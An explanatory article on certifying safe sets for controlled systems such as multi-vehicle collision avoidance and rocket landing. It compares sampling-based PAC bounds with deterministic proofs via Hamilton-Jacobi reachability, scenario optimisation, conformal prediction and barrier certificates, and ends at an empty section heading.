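# Probabilistic and Deterministic Safety Certification: Sampled Safe Sets and Rare Failure Regions

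## Safe sets, failure regions and what a certificate claims

Safety certification of a controlled system establishes, before the system is used, the starting conditions from which it will avoid failure. It is part of control theory and formal verification, and is usually applied to aircraft, cars, drones and robots, a growing number of which are steered by neural networks. A certificate is a statement about a set of states, together with the evidence for it. A deterministic certificate is a proof that no state in the set leads to failure, given a mathematical model of the system and the model's assumptions. A probabilistic certificate uses tests of randomly chosen states to bound the share of the set from which the system fails.

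Engineers disagree about which kind of certificate to trust, partly because each has a drawback. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, notes that formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly, while statistical verification suits uncertain systems but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ordinary testing and simulation give no formal guarantee.

### Three vehicles that must not collide

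A standard test problem has three vehicles moving in a plane. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, certified a safe set for it by sampling, and they returned to it a year later. The state of the system is the list of numbers that fixes its present condition. Here each vehicle has two position coordinates, p_x and p_y, and a heading θ, so the state has nine numbers and the dimension d is 9. Each vehicle obeys the same three equations of motion:

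dp_x/dt = v cos θ, dp_y/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u

Each vehicle moves at a constant speed v = 0.6, so it cannot brake, and its turn rate u can take any value between −1.1 and 1.1. A collision occurs when any two vehicles come within R = 0.25 of each other. The tightest circle a vehicle can drive has a radius of 0.6/1.1, about 0.55, which is more than twice the collision distance.

A controller is a rule that turns the current state and time into the three vehicles' turn rates. A rollout is one simulated run under that controller from a single starting state until a fixed time horizon T. The safe set S is the set of starting states from which the controlled system is claimed never to fail within the horizon. The failure region F is the part of S from which it does fail. F depends on the controller as well as on the vehicles. A starting state in S belongs to F if this controller crashes the vehicles,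 even if better steering would have saved them.

### The backward reachable tube and the value function

From some states, a collision is unavoidable even though none has happened yet. Two vehicles driving head-on at each other from 0.3 apart will collide almost at once, because neither can turn far enough in the time left. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the system enters a collision at some moment before T, whatever the steering, together with the states already in collision. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to the target, here a collision, at exactly the final time. Safety analysis needs the tube because it must also count collisions that happen earlier in the run. (A forward reachable set contains the states a system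 can get to from given starting states.) The states outside the tube form the largest safe set that any controller could achieve.

To compute the tube, engineers attach a number to every state. Let ℓ(x) be the smallest distance between any two vehicles in state x, minus R, so that ℓ is zero or negative exactly when there is a collision. The value function V(x, t) is the best that steering can do for the worst moment still to come:

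V(x, t) = max over steering of ( min over times τ from t to T of ℓ(x(τ)) )

If V(x, 0) is positive, some steering keeps all three vehicles apart. If it is zero or negative, no steering can, and x lies in the tube. V also measures how far apart the vehicles can stay, so a value of 0.1 means that the best steering keeps every pair at least 0.35 apart.

V solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, in which f(x, u) stands for the equations of motion:

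min { ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V } = 0, with H = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u), and V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

At the final time no future remains, so V equals ℓ, and a solver works backwards from that condition. The term ℓ − V prevents V from rising above the present margin, so a collision counts even if the vehicles separate afterwards. The solution also supplies a controller, which steers to raise V as fast as possible. In the three-vehicle problem, each vehicle's turn rate u enters H only through its product with that vehicle's ∂V/∂θ. The best choice is therefore always to turn at the maximum rate, left or right depending on the sign of the derivative, and an error in that sign turns the vehicle the wrong way.

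The classical solvers store V on a grid. With 101 points along each axis, a three-dimensional problem needs about a million values, and the nine-dimensional one needs about 10¹⁸. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit of direct grid methods at about five dimensions. Its method, also called DeepReach, trains a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an approximate value, written Ṽ below. Nobody has correct values of V to train on in nine dimensions, so the training uses the equation itself. Each step draws random states, computes the left-hand side of the equation from the network's derivatives, and adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to zero. Training begins at the final time, where V equals ℓ, and gradually extends to earlier times. Both the equation and the controller need the derivatives of V, so the network uses sine activations, because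 the more common piecewise-linear units represent derivatives poorly.

Bansal and Tomlin's three-vehicle problem was harder in one respect than Lin and Bansal's version above, in which all three vehicles cooperate. One vehicle was a pursuer trying to cause a crash, so the tube had to allow for its worst behaviour. After 20 hours of training, the network had found positions from which the pursuer could force the other two to collide, although a pairwise analysis had marked those positions as safe.

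Learning the value function introduces approximation error. On a two-vehicle problem with a known solution, Bansal and Tomlin measured an error of 0.43% of the volume, and they acknowledged that inevitable prediction errors make theoretical guarantees hard to give. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause, which is that the training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned value can lie above the true one and an unsafe state can be classified as safe. Their method pushes the errors towards the cautious side. Learned methods have since been applied to larger problems, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks of up to 80 dimensions. But a set read off from a trained network, such as all states with Ṽ(x, 0) > 0, is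 only a candidate for S and still has to be checked.

### Two claims about the failure region

J(x) is the smallest value of ℓ along the rollout that starts at x under the learned controller. F is the set of states x in S with J(x) ≤ 0, so in simulation, one rollout is enough to determine whether a given state is in F. Checking S can support two different claims.

The deterministic claim is

F is empty; that is, J(x) > 0 for every x in S.

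The probabilistic claim needs a sampling distribution P, the distribution from which the tester draws states in S. The mass of F, written P(F), is the probability that a state drawn from P falls in F. Under uniform sampling it is simply F's share of the volume of S. The claim is then

with confidence 1−β, P(F) ≤ ε.

The violation level ε is the certified upper bound on the mass of F. The confidence 1−β is the probability, over repeated random draws of the test sample, that the procedure gives a true bound. Statisticians call such a statement "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε. A PAC certificate for F also covers any states of the tube in S, from which no controller can avoid failure. No controller can do better than the best one, so J(x) never exceeds V(x, 0), and these states also lie in F.

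The PAC claim can hold even when the failure region is not empty, as it did in Lin and Bansal's 2022 experiment on the three vehicles. They first drew states from the whole state space, including those the network had marked as unsafe, and ran a rollout from each. Whenever some rollouts ended in a collision, they discarded every state whose learned value was no higher than the highest among the failures, and drew a new sample from the remaining states. They stopped at the first sample without a failure. With ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, each sample had 75,683 states, and the final safe set was 26% smaller than the one the network had proposed. Lin and Bansal then drew a million more states from the certified set and found a violation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The certificate was correct, since this rate is 1/200 of ε, but F still contained states that lead to a crash. If the true mass of F is 5 × 10⁻⁶,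 a sample of 75,683 states misses it entirely with probability 0.68, so a final sample without failures was more likely than not.

F can contain states even if its mass is exactly zero, since a single point in a nine-dimensional set has no volume. A bound on the mass also does not determine where F lies within S or what shape it has, and finding how wide a region of a given mass can be takes a separate calculation. The mass is measured under P, but the states a system encounters in use follow a separate operating distribution, under which the same region may have far more or far less mass.

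Givens and colleagues find the same division between deterministic and probabilistic claims in their proofs. They prove a deterministic result that if the error in the equation stays below some bound at every state and time, a corresponding shift of the learned tube makes it contain the whole true tube. But they add that finitely many samples can only estimate such a bound probabilistically, so using a sampled bound makes the theorem's conclusion probabilistic too.

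### The zero-failure rule

The simplest PAC certificate comes from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Fix S and the controller, then draw N states independently from P and run a rollout from each. If F has mass ε, one draw misses it with probability 1−ε, and all N draws miss it with probability (1−ε)^N. If F is larger than that, a clean sample is less likely still. So a tester who certifies P(F) ≤ ε after N rollouts without a failure will be wrong with probability at most (1−ε)^N. Requiring this to be no more than β and taking logarithms gives

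N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1−ε)), which is about ln(1/β)/ε for small ε.

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, state the rule as a theorem on worst-case performance. It is older than their paper: *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and separately Khargonekar and Tikku, with bringing sample-size bounds of this sort into control. The numbers of rollouts it demands, all of them free of failure, are these:

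| Violation level ε | β = 0.05 | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 688 | 3,666 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 69,075 | 368,396 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 36,841,344 |

Reducing β, the chance of a false bound, from one in 20 to one in 10¹⁶ multiplies the number of rollouts by only about 12, because β enters the formula only through its logarithm. Reducing the violation level ε by a factor of 100, however, requires 100 times as many rollouts. The formula does not include the dimension d, the equations of motion or the form of the controller. Three vehicles therefore need the same number of rollouts as one, although each rollout may take longer to compute.

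For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the rule requires 36,823 rollouts, about half as many as Lin and Bansal used. They used the looser formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) from scenario optimisation, a general method for solving optimisation problems with randomly sampled constraints.

The derivation requires that the draws be independent and that the tester settle on S before seeing the sample that certifies it. Both conditions are easy to break in practice. Someone who tests a candidate, corrects it and tests again gets several chances to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues deal with this by dividing β among the rounds and drawing fresh states each time. In one version of their scheme, round j needs about ln(π²j²/(6β))/ε samples, all free of failures. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, the fourth round needs only about 9% more samples than a single test would. The zero-failure rule also doesn't cover tests with k > 0 observed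 failures, but *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) gives a more general formula that does.

With β = 0.05, the numerator ln(1/β) is 2.996, which gives the rule of three used in statistics. After N trials without a failure, 3/N is an upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence. Three hundred rollouts without a failure support a bound of one in a hundred, and a million support a bound of three in a million. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use under drug regulations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a caution that applies equally to vehicles: detecting no events does not show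 that a drug never causes the effect, and readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

### Four positions

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, sort the guarantees that engineers derive from data into statistical ones, ones that rest on a smoothness bound, and ones that exploit the known structure of a system. The dispute over safe sets runs along similar lines, with proof from a model on one side and a more aggressive use of sampling on the other. It has four main positions:

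- Certify the set by random sampling and accept a bound on the mass of F, as Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) do in *From Global to Local* when they use scenario optimisation to certify a learned safe set as a whole.
- Prove safety at every state, as Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) set out to do in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, where an automated logic solver bounds the error of a learned value function over the whole domain.
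- Combine samples with a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, so that a test at one state also covers the states near it.
- Search deliberately for rare failures, drawing more samples where they seem likely, and weight the results to recover the probability of failure under the original distribution.

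## The case for certifying a safe set by random sampling

Engineers can certify a safe set by random sampling while knowing very little about the system. They need a simulator that runs the controller from a chosen state, a way to draw states at random from S, and a test for whether a run failed. Lin and Bansal note that their procedure accepts any learned value function and controller, whether they come from a neural network, a grid solver or some other tool. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox built on the same principle. The user supplies a sampling function or simulator, and the toolbox computes how many samples to draw.

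Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) write in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that a PAC bound is the strongest guarantee achievable when engineers can observe a system only through its trajectories. They add that data-driven methods that exploit the system's structure need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the state dimension.

Random testing avoids that growth because each rollout contributes only a yes or a no. The tester counts k failures in N runs, and the distribution of that count depends only on N and the mass of F, however many numbers describe a state. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, checked this on simulated teams of wheeled robots. Each robot had 30 seconds to come within 0.1 metres of its goal while staying at least 0.15 metres from the others.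 For ε = 0.0275 and β = 10⁻⁶ the zero-failure rule requires 496 runs, and they used 500. A test case consists of 15 numbers for three robots (nine for the starting state and six for the goals) and 30 for six robots. They repeated the 500-run procedure 50 times for each team size and estimated how much mass each bound had missed. The most that any bound missed was 1.14% for three robots and 1.46% for six, compared with the permitted 2.75%.

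Some of those 50 trials still failed to certify safety. Akella and colleagues gave every run a score that is negative when the robots break a requirement, and their method computes a lower bound on the scores of at least 97.25% of runs. In one three-robot trial the bound was −2.26. This bound was correct, but because it was negative, it did not show that the robots were safe.

### The binomial bound

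The binomial bound extends the zero-failure rule to tests with any number of failures. The tester samples N states and runs the rollouts in the same way, then counts the k that fail. If the failure region had mass ε, the probability of seeing k failures or fewer would be

B(k; N, ε) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. This probability falls as ε rises, because a larger region is harder to miss. The tester finds the largest ε for which B(k; N, ε) is still at least β, and reports it as the violation level. For any larger mass, a count as low as k would have had a probability below β.

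To see why the reported bound holds with confidence 1−β, let p be the true mass of F. The reported ε is too small only if the count k is so low that B(k; N, p) < β. Let k* be the highest such count. The bound then fails only if the tester draws k* or fewer failures, which happens with probability B(k*; N, p) < β. The argument allows k to be random, so the tester doesn't have to guess it beforehand, but must still fix S before the draw. When k = 0, the sum has only one term, (1−ε)^N, which gives the zero-failure rule.

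For a test of one million rollouts, the bound gives these violation levels:

| Failures k | Observed rate | ε at β = 0.05 | ε at β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The penalty for an extremely small β shrinks as the number of failures grows, from a factor of about 12 with no failures to less than two with 100. Lin and Bansal argue that with such a small β, 1−β is so close to 1 that it has no practical importance, which leaves only ε to consider.

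### Scenario optimisation

The bound reached safe sets by way of scenario optimisation. Calafiore and Campi set out the method for control in *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006), and Campi, Garatti and Prandini surveyed it in 2009. It addresses problems in which an engineer chooses m numbers to minimise a cost, subject to a constraint that must hold for every value of some uncertain quantity. There are usually infinitely many such values, so the engineer draws N of them at random and solves the problem with only those N constraints. The theory requires convexity, which means that any mixture of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. The probability that the solution violates more than a mass ε of the constraints is then at most

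Σ (from i = 0 to m−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i)

The formula depends on the number of decisions m, not on the dimension of the uncertain quantity, because at most m of the sampled constraints determine the optimum. In the three-vehicle problem, the uncertain quantity is a starting state with nine coordinates, but the engineer chooses only one number, the cut-off above which a learned value counts as safe. So m is 1, and the sum reduces to (1−ε)^N. The convexity condition applies only to the cut-off, so the outcome of a rollout can depend on the starting state in any way.

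Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much using fewer samples loosens the certified set. They fed a small neural network random inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and tested whether 99.9% of the outputs stayed within 20,000 of the origin. Their scenario formula needed 12,510 samples at 99.9% confidence. A method that uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to estimate the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.001 needed 3,800,452. Both methods certified the set, but the larger sample allowed the radius to be reduced to about 770, while the scenario method reduced it only to about 16,200 because a scenario solution must cover the most extreme sample.

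The same sensitivity appeared when Lin and Bansal tested their 2022 method on a problem with a known answer. One vehicle had to avoid a circular obstacle, so the state had three variables and a grid solver could compute the true tube. They deliberately undertrained the network, using 8,000 epochs instead of the usual 100,000, and part of its proposed safe set was unsafe. Sampling raised the cut-off from 0 to 0.3728. In the slices they compared, the corrected tube enclosed the entire true tube, and a million further draws from the safe set gave a violation rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

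But the network's errors clustered around one heading, and the higher cut-off removed safe states at every heading. Lin and Bansal then trained a second network to predict the results of rollouts, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and gave each group its own cut-off, which enlarged the safe set by 35%. The choice of groups matters a great deal, but they left it to later work. Smith and colleagues have since worked on local certificates. With a properly trained network, the cut-off was −0.0016, so the learned set had been slightly too cautious and sampling enlarged it.

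Another remedy is to let the solution ignore a few extreme samples. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A sampling-and-discarding approach to chance-constrained optimization*, proved that an engineer may discard k of the N constraints to get a better solution, provided that

C(k+m−1, k) × Σ (from i = 0 to k+m−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

With m = 1 the factor in front equals 1 and the sum runs to k, which is the binomial bound again.

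### Certifying the three vehicles with failures in the sample

Lin and Bansal applied the discarding theorem to neural reachable tubes in 2023, again using the three vehicles. They ran N = 3,684,118 rollouts, the number for which the zero-failure rule gives ε = 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻¹⁶. At this sample size, their earlier method, which needs a sample without failures, certified 56% of the state space by volume as 99.999% safe.

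A larger candidate set produced k = 731 failures in a sample of the same size. The binomial bound certified this set, which has a volume of 0.81, as 99.974% safe. The certified volume was almost 50% larger than before, but ε rose from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is about a third higher than the observed failure rate of 1.98 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering the confidence to 90% would have raised the certified safety only to 99.979%.

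Whether this is a good trade depends on how safe the added states are. Each set contains the states where the same learned function exceeds some cut-off, so the smaller set lies inside the larger. At a violation level of 10⁻⁵, the inner set contains at most about 25 of the 731 failures. The rest are in the outer layer, where roughly one state in 1,600 fails. The 99.974% figure is an average over both regions, and an engineer who knew where a vehicle would start could reasonably prefer a separate figure for each.

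Allowing failures also changes what extra rollouts can achieve. Under the 2022 method, a larger sample of the same set is more likely to contain a failure, so more rollouts can only certify a smaller set at a stricter level. With failures allowed, the bound on a fixed set's failure rate tightens towards the true rate as the sample grows. The largest volume Lin and Bansal could certify at 99.968% therefore grew with the number of rollouts, N, up to a limit set by the network's errors.

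To get past that limit they retrained the network. They drew new states, ran a rollout from each, and taught the network to predict J(x), the smallest margin along the rollout. Errors on the cautious side counted only a thousandth as much as errors that made a state look safer than it was. They then certified the new sets with the binomial bound, at ε ≤ 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶:

| Problem | State dimension | Certified volume before retraining | After retraining |
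|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the rocket problems, S contains the states from which the rocket reaches a landing zone, so a failure is a run that misses the zone. The rocket's state is its position, heading, velocity and rate of rotation. Retraining recovered many states in the lower left of the state space. Runs from those states leave the region on which the network had trained, so the network's values there were wrong, but it still ranked states well enough to steer the rocket to the ground.

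In the last problem, the rocket had to land without entering no-go zones 100 metres high beside the landing zone. No cut-off of the original network gave a set that met ε ≤ 10⁻⁴, so the certified volume was zero. Only the function that separates good starting states from bad ones improved, while the controller and the rocket stayed the same. The zero volume was therefore due to the learned function and did not show how many starting states the controller could handle.

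Other groups now use detected failures in a similar way. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the learned certificate wrongly marks as safe and train on them. They used the refined certificates as a safety filter in a physics simulator and in real autonomous racing, and recorded no constraint violations. These test results are encouraging, but they do not themselves bound the mass of F. Givens and colleagues address the same weakness earlier in the process with cautious training, which fits into existing DeepReach applications and should leave fewer failures for a sample to find.

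### Conformal prediction and the holdout method

Lin and Bansal also derived their bound from split conformal prediction, a machine-learning method that puts error margins around the output of any predictor. The user scores each case, with higher scores meaning worse, and fixes an error rate α. The user then draws N calibration cases and sets a threshold at the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new case's score falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. For a safe set, the score of a state x is −J(x), so a score of zero or more is a failure.

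That guarantee is an average over all possible calibration samples. For any one sample, the coverage (the share of new cases at or below the threshold) can be higher or lower. Suppose the threshold is the (N−k)-th smallest score, for some k fixed in advance. If the scores have a continuous distribution, replacing each score with the fraction of the population that scores lower turns the N scores into N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is the (N−k)-th smallest of these numbers, which has a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution with mean (N−k)/(N+1).

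The coverage is below 1−ε exactly when at most k of the N uniform numbers exceed 1−ε, which has probability B(k; N, ε). This gives the binomial bound. Lin and Bansal also proved that split conformal prediction always reduces to a scenario problem with one decision variable, in which the user discards the k largest scores.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also worked in the opposite direction and recovered known scenario bounds by choosing suitable conformal scores. A later paper with almost the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the link to general sample-and-discard design procedures. It describes the value of this extension as mainly interpretive, since the resulting bounds are no stronger than the classical ones.

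The holdout method is the simplest of the three. The engineer finishes the set, tests it on samples that were not used to build it, and applies the binomial bound to the number of failures. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the other two and found a mistake in Lin and Bansal's conformal argument. Lin and Bansal set α to (k+1)/(N+1), where k was the number of failures they had observed, but the conformal guarantee holds only if the user fixes α before seeing the data.

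The order matters because conformal prediction makes a separate statement for each possible k, each with a chance of up to β of being false. A tester who looks at the scores and then picks k to fit them is choosing among N+1 statements, and may choose a false one. Dietrich and colleagues correct for this with a union bound, which limits the chance that any of several statements is false to the sum of their separate chances. Each statement is then allowed a chance of at most β/(N+1) of being false, so the tester must solve B(k; N, ε) = β/(N+1) instead of B(k; N, ε) = β. The resulting ε is always larger than the holdout bound.

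In Lin and Bansal's main experiment, which had 731 failures, the repair would raise ε by only about 6%, to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The relative increase would be larger for a sample of the same size with no failures, where ε would rise from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Even this is unnecessary for Lin and Bansal, because their formula is also the holdout formula, whose derivation does not require k in advance. For a set fixed before the draw, the boundary between success and failure is J(x) = 0 whatever the sample contains. Only the number of failures, k, is random, and the binomial argument already allows for that. A conformal threshold, by contrast, depends on the data. The discarding theorem also takes k as given, so Lin and Bansal's scenario proof needs the holdout argument too. With that argument, the figure of 99.974% holds for any single set chosen before the draw, though comparing many sets on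 one sample is a different problem.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on the Duffing oscillator, a simple mechanical system with chaotic motion. They fitted an ellipsoid meant to contain the oscillator's later states, then computed an upper bound ε on the probability of a state landing outside it, with the confidence parameter β set to 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 test samples, the average ε over 50 trials was 0.0226 for the holdout method and 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the averages were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

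The second experiment compared conformal prediction, with α fixed in advance at 0.05, to scenario optimisation with discarding at ε = 0.05. With 72,347 samples, the two methods produced nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, the scenario method discarded only 6 and shrank the ellipsoid's volume by 0.2, whereas conformal prediction left out 51 and shrank it by 3.2. The results differ because the two methods offer different 95% guarantees, which are easy to confuse. Conformal prediction aims for 95% coverage on average, so it leaves out about 5% of the samples. The scenario method has to reach 95% coverage with near certainty, so it can discard very few samples when the sample is small.

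Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound on a finished set. They recommend scenario optimisation for engineers who want to learn the set and certify it from the same data, which the other two methods do not allow.

### Barrier certificates learned from samples

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has gone into PAC barrier certificates, another approach to learning a set and certifying it together. A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. At every step, whatever the disturbance, the next value of h must also be at least γ times the current one, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. If this is true at every state, the system can never leave the safe set, because h can never become negative. The condition concerns single steps, so a sample can consist of short transitions instead of whole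 rollouts.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, learn h without knowing either the equations of motion or the distribution of the disturbances. Their function has m adjustable coefficients. A linear program sets the coefficients so as to minimise the largest amount by which any sampled transition breaks the condition, and the method issues a certificate only if that amount is zero. With confidence 1−β, all but a mass ε of the states then have a probability of at most ρ of leaving the safe set at the next step. The required number of samples is

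N ≥ 2 (ln(1/β) + m + 1) / (ερ)

With ε = ρ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, a problem with two state variables needed 15,053 samples and 0.2 seconds of computation. A more general version of the theory allows functions whose coefficients enter nonlinearly, such as neural networks, but under its formula the same problem would need about 127,000 samples.

The strongest argument for sampling is that the number of samples needed does not depend on the system's dimension. This holds in full for testing a finished set, but an engineer who also learns the certificate from the sample keeps the advantage only if the number of coefficients stays small. Wu and colleagues state that their number of samples is independent of dimension, and their formula contains the number of coefficients, m, rather than the dimension, d. However, their polynomial h has more coefficients in higher dimensions. The sample sizes they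 report correspond to m = 2^d, which is 4 coefficients for two state variables and 128 for seven, where the method needed 114,253 samples. At the same settings, nine state variables would require about 420,000 samples and twenty about 840 million.

Wu and colleagues compared their sampling method with sum-of-squares programming, which requires known polynomial equations and searches for a polynomial that provably meets the barrier conditions everywhere. In one two-variable system, sum-of-squares programming found no valid certificate, while the sampling method issued one. Some disturbances do push that system out of the safe set, but when Wu and colleagues simulated a thousand successors from each of a million random states, all one billion stayed inside. Both results are justified because these disturbances can occur but are rare enough for a bound on their probability to hold.

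When the system is noisy, how the sampling budget is divided between states and disturbances also matters. In that example, 1,000 states with one disturbance each supported the claim that at least 80% of states stay safe with probability at least 0.80. Drawing ten disturbances for each of 1,000 states raised that probability to 0.96. Wu and colleagues also corrected an earlier theorem whose proof had used the same samples in two places that needed independent ones. Together with the correction by Dietrich and colleagues, this makes two published guarantees of this kind whose proofs mishandled the sample, even though the arithmetic of the bounds is easy.

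A guarantee for one step is weak on its own, because a system that leaves the safe set with probability 0.05 at each step has about a 64% chance of leaving within 20 steps. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) extends PAC barrier certificates to a fixed number of steps and derives sample sizes in three ways, including scenario optimisation. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) addresses policies trained by reinforcement learning, which may act at random, and uses sampled trajectories to fit two linear functions that bound the barrier certificate from above and below.

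*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) removes the time limit by using a robust invariant set, a region that the system never leaves once inside, whatever the disturbance. The certificate then has to show that the system reaches this region safely within a finite time, a claim that samples can support. After that, the system stays safe indefinitely because it remains in the region.

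## The case for proving safety at every state

The claim that a system never fails from S covers every state in S, so one failing state disproves it and no number of successful rollouts can prove it. Lin and Bansal's 2022 certificate for the three vehicles was correct, but the certified set contained states that lead to a collision, so the set could not have been proved safe. A proof covers regions that were not sampled, and it holds for every distribution of starting states, so engineers do not have to guess where the system will start.

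An experiment by Clement and colleagues suggests what random sampling can miss. They trained a safety certificate for a three-joint robot arm with a six-dimensional state. In one version, they drew states uniformly, kept those that violated the certificate's conditions and retrained on them. After 5,000 rounds, they still had no certificate that a solver could verify. When they instead mapped out whole regions of violations and drew states from those, they had a verified certificate after about 2,100 rounds. The violations that uniform sampling missed may have had very little volume, so the result is consistent with a PAC bound.

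To cover infinitely many states, a proof replaces the claim about whole runs with a condition on single steps. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use two such conditions. With signs chosen so that positive values mean safe, they are:

if Ṽ(x) > 0, then ℓ(x) > 0

if Ṽ(x) > 0, then Ṽ(next state) > 0

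If Ṽ meets these conditions, a run that starts with Ṽ > 0 stays safe forever, as with a barrier certificate. Ṽ doesn't have to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Yang and colleagues chose these conditions because a neural network's approximation errors make it almost impossible to verify the equation exactly. The hard part is checking an inequality at every state, and engineers have several ways to do it.

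### Solving the equation on a grid

A grid solver computes the value function directly, which works well in low dimensions. Jang and Xiao (2026) report in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a grid solver needs 53 to 248 milliseconds for a car with three state variables. They put the practical limit at about six variables, one more than Bansal and Tomlin did.

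A change of coordinates can reduce the number of dimensions a grid has to cover. Givens and colleagues studied two aircraft, one pursuing the other, whose positions and headings take six numbers to describe. Only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, so a three-dimensional grid is enough to solve the six-dimensional problem. The same change would reduce the three-vehicle problem from nine dimensions to six, which is about the most a grid can handle.

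The grid solution is also an approximation, although people using other methods usually treat it as exact. The value function has kinks where the best steering switches direction, and Solanki and colleagues point out that these cause numerical errors even in high-order schemes. Refining the grid reduces the errors, but it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

### Sum-of-squares barrier certificates

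Algebra can settle an inequality for all states at once. The polynomial x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x, and nobody needs to try any values. Sum-of-squares programming looks for identities of this kind. To show that a polynomial p is never negative on the set where κ(x) ≥ 0, the solver looks for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ such that

p(x) = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x) κ(x)

Both terms on the right are nonnegative on that set, so p is too. Finding σ₀ and σ₁ means solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. For a barrier certificate h, the solver must show that the region h ≥ 0 contains no unsafe state and that, wherever h = 0, some allowed control keeps h from falling.

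The method requires polynomial equations of motion, but most robots' equations contain sines and cosines. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, make the equations polynomial without approximation by replacing cos θ and sin θ with two new variables, c and s, and adding the equation c² + s² = 1. They tested the method on a turning vehicle with five state variables and a planar multirotor, a simplified drone, with six. Both had to avoid a circular obstacle.

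A single barrier for the vehicle took 5.9 minutes to compute and covered an estimated 56% of the test states. For the multirotor, similar coverage took 114 minutes. A second method builds several barriers in turn, each for a fixed control. It covered more than 99% of the test states for both systems in under half a minute. Chaubey and colleagues estimated these percentages by sampling, but the safety proof applies to every state inside the certified region.

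The amount of computation rises with the number of polynomial coefficients. A degree-four polynomial in n variables has (n+4)(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)/24 of them, which gives 210 for the vehicle and 330 for the multirotor after the change of variables. The three vehicles would have twelve variables and 1,820 coefficients. This growth is slower than a grid's, but the matrices in the semidefinite program grow too. The search can also fail, and as Samari and colleagues note, an engineer who can't find a valid barrier certificate can't conclude anything about whether the system is safe.

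### Checking a neural network

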